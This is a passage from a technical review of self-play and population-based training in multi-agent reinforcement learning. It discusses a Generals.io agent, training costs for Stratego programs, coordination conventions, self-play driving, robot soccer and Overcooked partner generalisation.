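Board games might be a special case, since AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both trained partly against past versions of themselves. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that learned a real-time strategy game by playing only against its current version. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid they can only partly see, and each tries to capture the other's base. The agent trained with an entropy bonus and no human games, and was rewarded only for winning.

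After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it played on the game's public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. That is much more repeated play against one skilled person than AlphaStar faced.

The agent also beat its predecessor in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. The predecessor had trained with human games, extra rewards and a small population of agents. The new agent also had a different network and much faster software, so the match doesn't show that dropping the population helped. Straka and colleagues did not test whether adding old opponents would have made the agent stronger.

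They did find a way to get some of the benefit of training against old opponents with little extra computation. For the version they entered on the ladder, they averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From round 4,000 onwards, this average always beat the latest version, with a mean lead of 65 Elo points. They suggest that averaging preserves skills against strategies that the latest version no longer encounters, but they leave the reason open. In Stratego, averaging gave similar or slightly better results and less variation between runs.

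Every game also used a new random map, and the bases started only a few squares apart and moved further apart as the agent improved. The agent's training varied considerably, even without a varied population.

### What training cost

Saving computing power is one of the main attractions of training without a population. The published figures cover very different games and hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison:

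| System | Opponents in training | Reported training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | League of 12 learning agents and all their stored versions | 44 days on 32 AI chips per agent |
| DeepNash, Stratego | Itself | 2 to 3 months on 1,024 AI-chip nodes |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Itself | 1 week on 16 graphics processors, then 4 days on 4 |
| Generals.io agent | Its current version | 7 days on 4 graphics processors |

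Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices, and training Ataraxos less than $8,000. The DeepNash estimate relies on one developer's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos also needed about a thirtieth as many games. The savings came from better algorithms, software and hardware rather than from avoiding a population, since neither program used a league.

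Training against old opponents doesn't have to take much compute either. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated team of drones to catch another drone that was learning to escape. Each side played half its games against the other's latest version and half against stored versions, chosen by AlphaStar's rule. Training took about five and a half hours on one consumer graphics processor. They conclude that the stored opponents made the policies more robust. Training extra agents, such as exploiters, is the compute-intensive part of a league, and keeping old copies adds little.

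### Weak opponents and teammates

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't necessarily take advantage of mistakes. In many large games, as in RPS-X, some moves are simply bad, and an equilibrium strategy beats players who make them, even with no information about those players. Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of five old Stratego programs, so low exploitability can be enough to beat weak players reliably. But it doesn't guarantee winning by as much as possible, which is a limitation in poker, where the size of a win counts.

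Teamwork is a bigger problem for the objection. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that learns its half of any equilibrium is safe against every opponent, including one that has learned a different equilibrium. This guarantee does not hold when two players need to cooperate.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Each convention is an equilibrium, but a driver who has learned "left" will crash into one who has learned "right". The penalty that worked well in rock-paper-scissors makes things worse here, because with α at 1 and random play as the reference, both drivers learn to pick a side at random and crash half the time. A weaker penalty lets them settle on a convention, but which one depends on how training began.

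Ataraxos averaged a record 24.65 points out of 25 in two-player games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. But its partner was another copy of Ataraxos, which had learned to interpret hints in the same way, so the score doesn't show whether Ataraxos avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues raised.

PSRO does not solve the problem either, because its guarantees also apply only to zero-sum games. Yang and colleagues hoped that agents would learn rules for sharing roads, such as punishing drivers who overuse a route, but warned that solving one such dilemma can create another.

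### One driver with many goals

Yang and colleagues proposed driving as the test for diversity, and the most impressive driving result came from self-play with a single network. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, could produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

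The same network controlled every road user. Extra inputs told it each one's size, how it moved and how its reward weighted goals such as comfort and staying in lane. The training program randomised these inputs, so the network learned to act as cautious and aggressive drivers, and as cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

The policy was trained without human data, yet it beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks that it had not trained on, including recorded scenes with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

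This is strong evidence against the idea that robust driving needs a population of separate agents or a bonus for being different. The approach also comes close to providing the varied, learned traffic that Yang and colleagues wanted. One network with many settings can supply behavioural diversity, just as one network supplied all ten players in the diverse chess team. The main difference is that here the designers chose what to vary, so a kind of driver that none of the settings can produce would still be unfamiliar.

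The main results also describe the whole system, so they can't show how much of the performance came from the varied rewards and vehicles and how much came from the amount of driving. Training the policy for the same distance with identical cars and goals would help to separate the two. Because recorded cars don't react, tests on recordings are also weak evidence about merging or turning, where drivers have to respond to each other.

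### New partners or new kitchens

Varying the environment during training can also make a policy robust to differences unrelated to opponents, such as a slightly different floor or motor, which training against old opponents would not prepare it for. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoid robots in simulation against saved copies of themselves, while randomising the physics and giving the robots random pushes. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, the policy succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and, without further training, in 29 of 50 on a real robot. The researchers credit this transfer to the varied physics and the pushes, along with fast control.

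It is less obvious that a varied environment can prepare an agent for an unfamiliar partner. Researchers have tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn shared points for cooking and serving soup. Two copies of the same agent can learn a very efficient routine, such as always passing onions across the same counter, but a person who doesn't know the routine gets in the way.

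Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dealt with this by varying the partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and save three versions of each: untrained, partly trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze all of these and train a new agent to cook with them.

The new agent scored higher than agents trained through ordinary self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human players. This was true when it was paired with unfamiliar programs and with people, who also preferred it as a partner. This is some of the clearest evidence that varied training partners help, and the method doesn't use a diversity bonus.

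Much of the benefit came from the unfinished partners. Without them, the new agent did considerably worse with unfamiliar partners. Old versions mainly guard against forgetting in StarCraft, but in the kitchen they also resemble partners who are slow or make mistakes, as people often do.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They wrote a program that can generate billions of solvable layouts, and trained one policy to cook with a copy of itself across many of them. They report that the policy outperformed competing methods when it worked with people, both in measured results and in people's opinions of it.

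Their explanation is that a routine built around one counter is useless in a kitchen without that counter, so the agents have to learn habits that work almost everywhere, such as keeping out of each other's way. People tend to share those habits. The method also doesn't require training dozens of partners first. It prepares the agent for new kitchens as well as new people, whereas training with many partners in one kitchen gives an agent no practice in any other.

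This is probably the best example of variety in the environment replacing variety among partners. Varying the environment should work less well when an arbitrary convention fits every environment. For example, two copies of a policy trained in a billion different kitchens could learn to pass each other on the left in all of them, and still collide with partners who pass on the right.
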